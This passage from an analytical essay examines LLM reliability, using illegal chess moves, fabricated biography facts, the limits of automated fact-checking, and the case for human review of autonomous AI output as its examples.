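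Marcus himself raises the objection that many people also fail with eight discs. He answers that people invented computers precisely to do tedious work without mistakes, and that an advanced AI system should be at least as dependable. This is a fair standard for a tool. It also changes the question, because ordinary software meets that standard only on the tasks its programmers wrote it for.

The evidence that chess performance predicts performance on other tasks is weak. *LLM CHESS* compared models' chess ratings with their scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, and found a correlation of 0.686. The reported p-value of 0.0888 corresponds to only seven entries, at least five of which must be o3-mini or o4-mini at different reasoning settings. With so few entries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.95. The ratings also measure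 how well a model plays, not just whether its moves are legal.

The researchers also contrast o3's chess rating of 758, not far above the average online player's, with o1's 74% on a mathematics competition for strong school students. Leading models have become much better at mathematics since o1, but in late 2026 GPT-6 Astra still attempted an illegal move about once in 200. Models' abilities are uneven enough that a model can be good at mathematics and still attempt illegal moves.

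The opposing view is that these failures are narrow, shrinking and avoidable. There is good evidence that they are shrinking. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, the share of first attempts that were legal rose from 47.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to over 99% for the best recent models, and OpenAI's figures for false claims in biographies fell sharply between o3 and GPT-5. It is harder to argue that the failures are narrow, since Rabanser and colleagues found inconsistent results on refunds, bookings and web research. Their study supports Marcus's practical warning about unreliability, but not his diagnosis.

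How closely a task resembles chess or biography is a better guide to a model's reliability than how difficult the task is. Computer code resembles chess because a program can run tests and reject some errors immediately. A list of references resembles a biography because an entry can look right even if the work it cites doesn't exist. In any long process where the model has to remember what it has already done, it can lose track, as it can in a chess game played from a move list.

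### Whether help from tools counts

A chess app that blocks illegal moves will never play one, whatever model it uses. Its players can rely on it to follow the rules, and they need not care whether the model or the other software is responsible. But a researcher can't learn from these games whether the model can track the board. Results obtained with such aids are therefore evidence about the whole system, but provide little evidence about the model by itself.

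Reliability depends partly on whether a tool only supplies information or can also block errors. A model given a list of legal moves can still choose an illegal one, but a program that rejects every illegal move prevents that move from being played. The program guarantees only legality, so the model might still make a legal move that gives away its queen.

No equally complete check exists for facts about people. Zhang and colleagues built software that searched the web for support and tested it on 200 answers by a small OpenAI model, 41 of them false. Using the amount of evidence found to tell a false answer from a true one would have worked 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Checking whether repeated answers contradicted each other would have worked 60% of the time. Most of the questions were about popular misconceptions, which many web pages repeat, so ordinary biographies might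 be easier to check.

An imperfect check can still help a great deal. Suppose it catches four out of five false claims and never rejects a true one. If a model gets 97% of its facts right, about 83% of its biographies would then contain no false claims, instead of 40%. One in six would still contain an error, and readers might trust those more because software had checked them.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more a system does without human review, the more reliable it needs to be. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant, but it would be unacceptable if nobody reviewed its work. Similarly, a journalist can use a flawed draft biography if she checks every claim before publication, but when the same text appears in an automatic summary at the top of a search page, it reaches readers unchecked.

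The severity of errors matters as well as their number. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An illegal move can at most lose a game, while an invented criminal conviction in a biography can damage someone's reputation. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

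Human review also depends on the reviewer. The experiments on fluent text suggest that reading a biography carefully isn't enough to find its false claims, so the journalist has to look up each claim. If checking takes longer than writing the biography from reliable sources would have, the model hasn't saved her any time.
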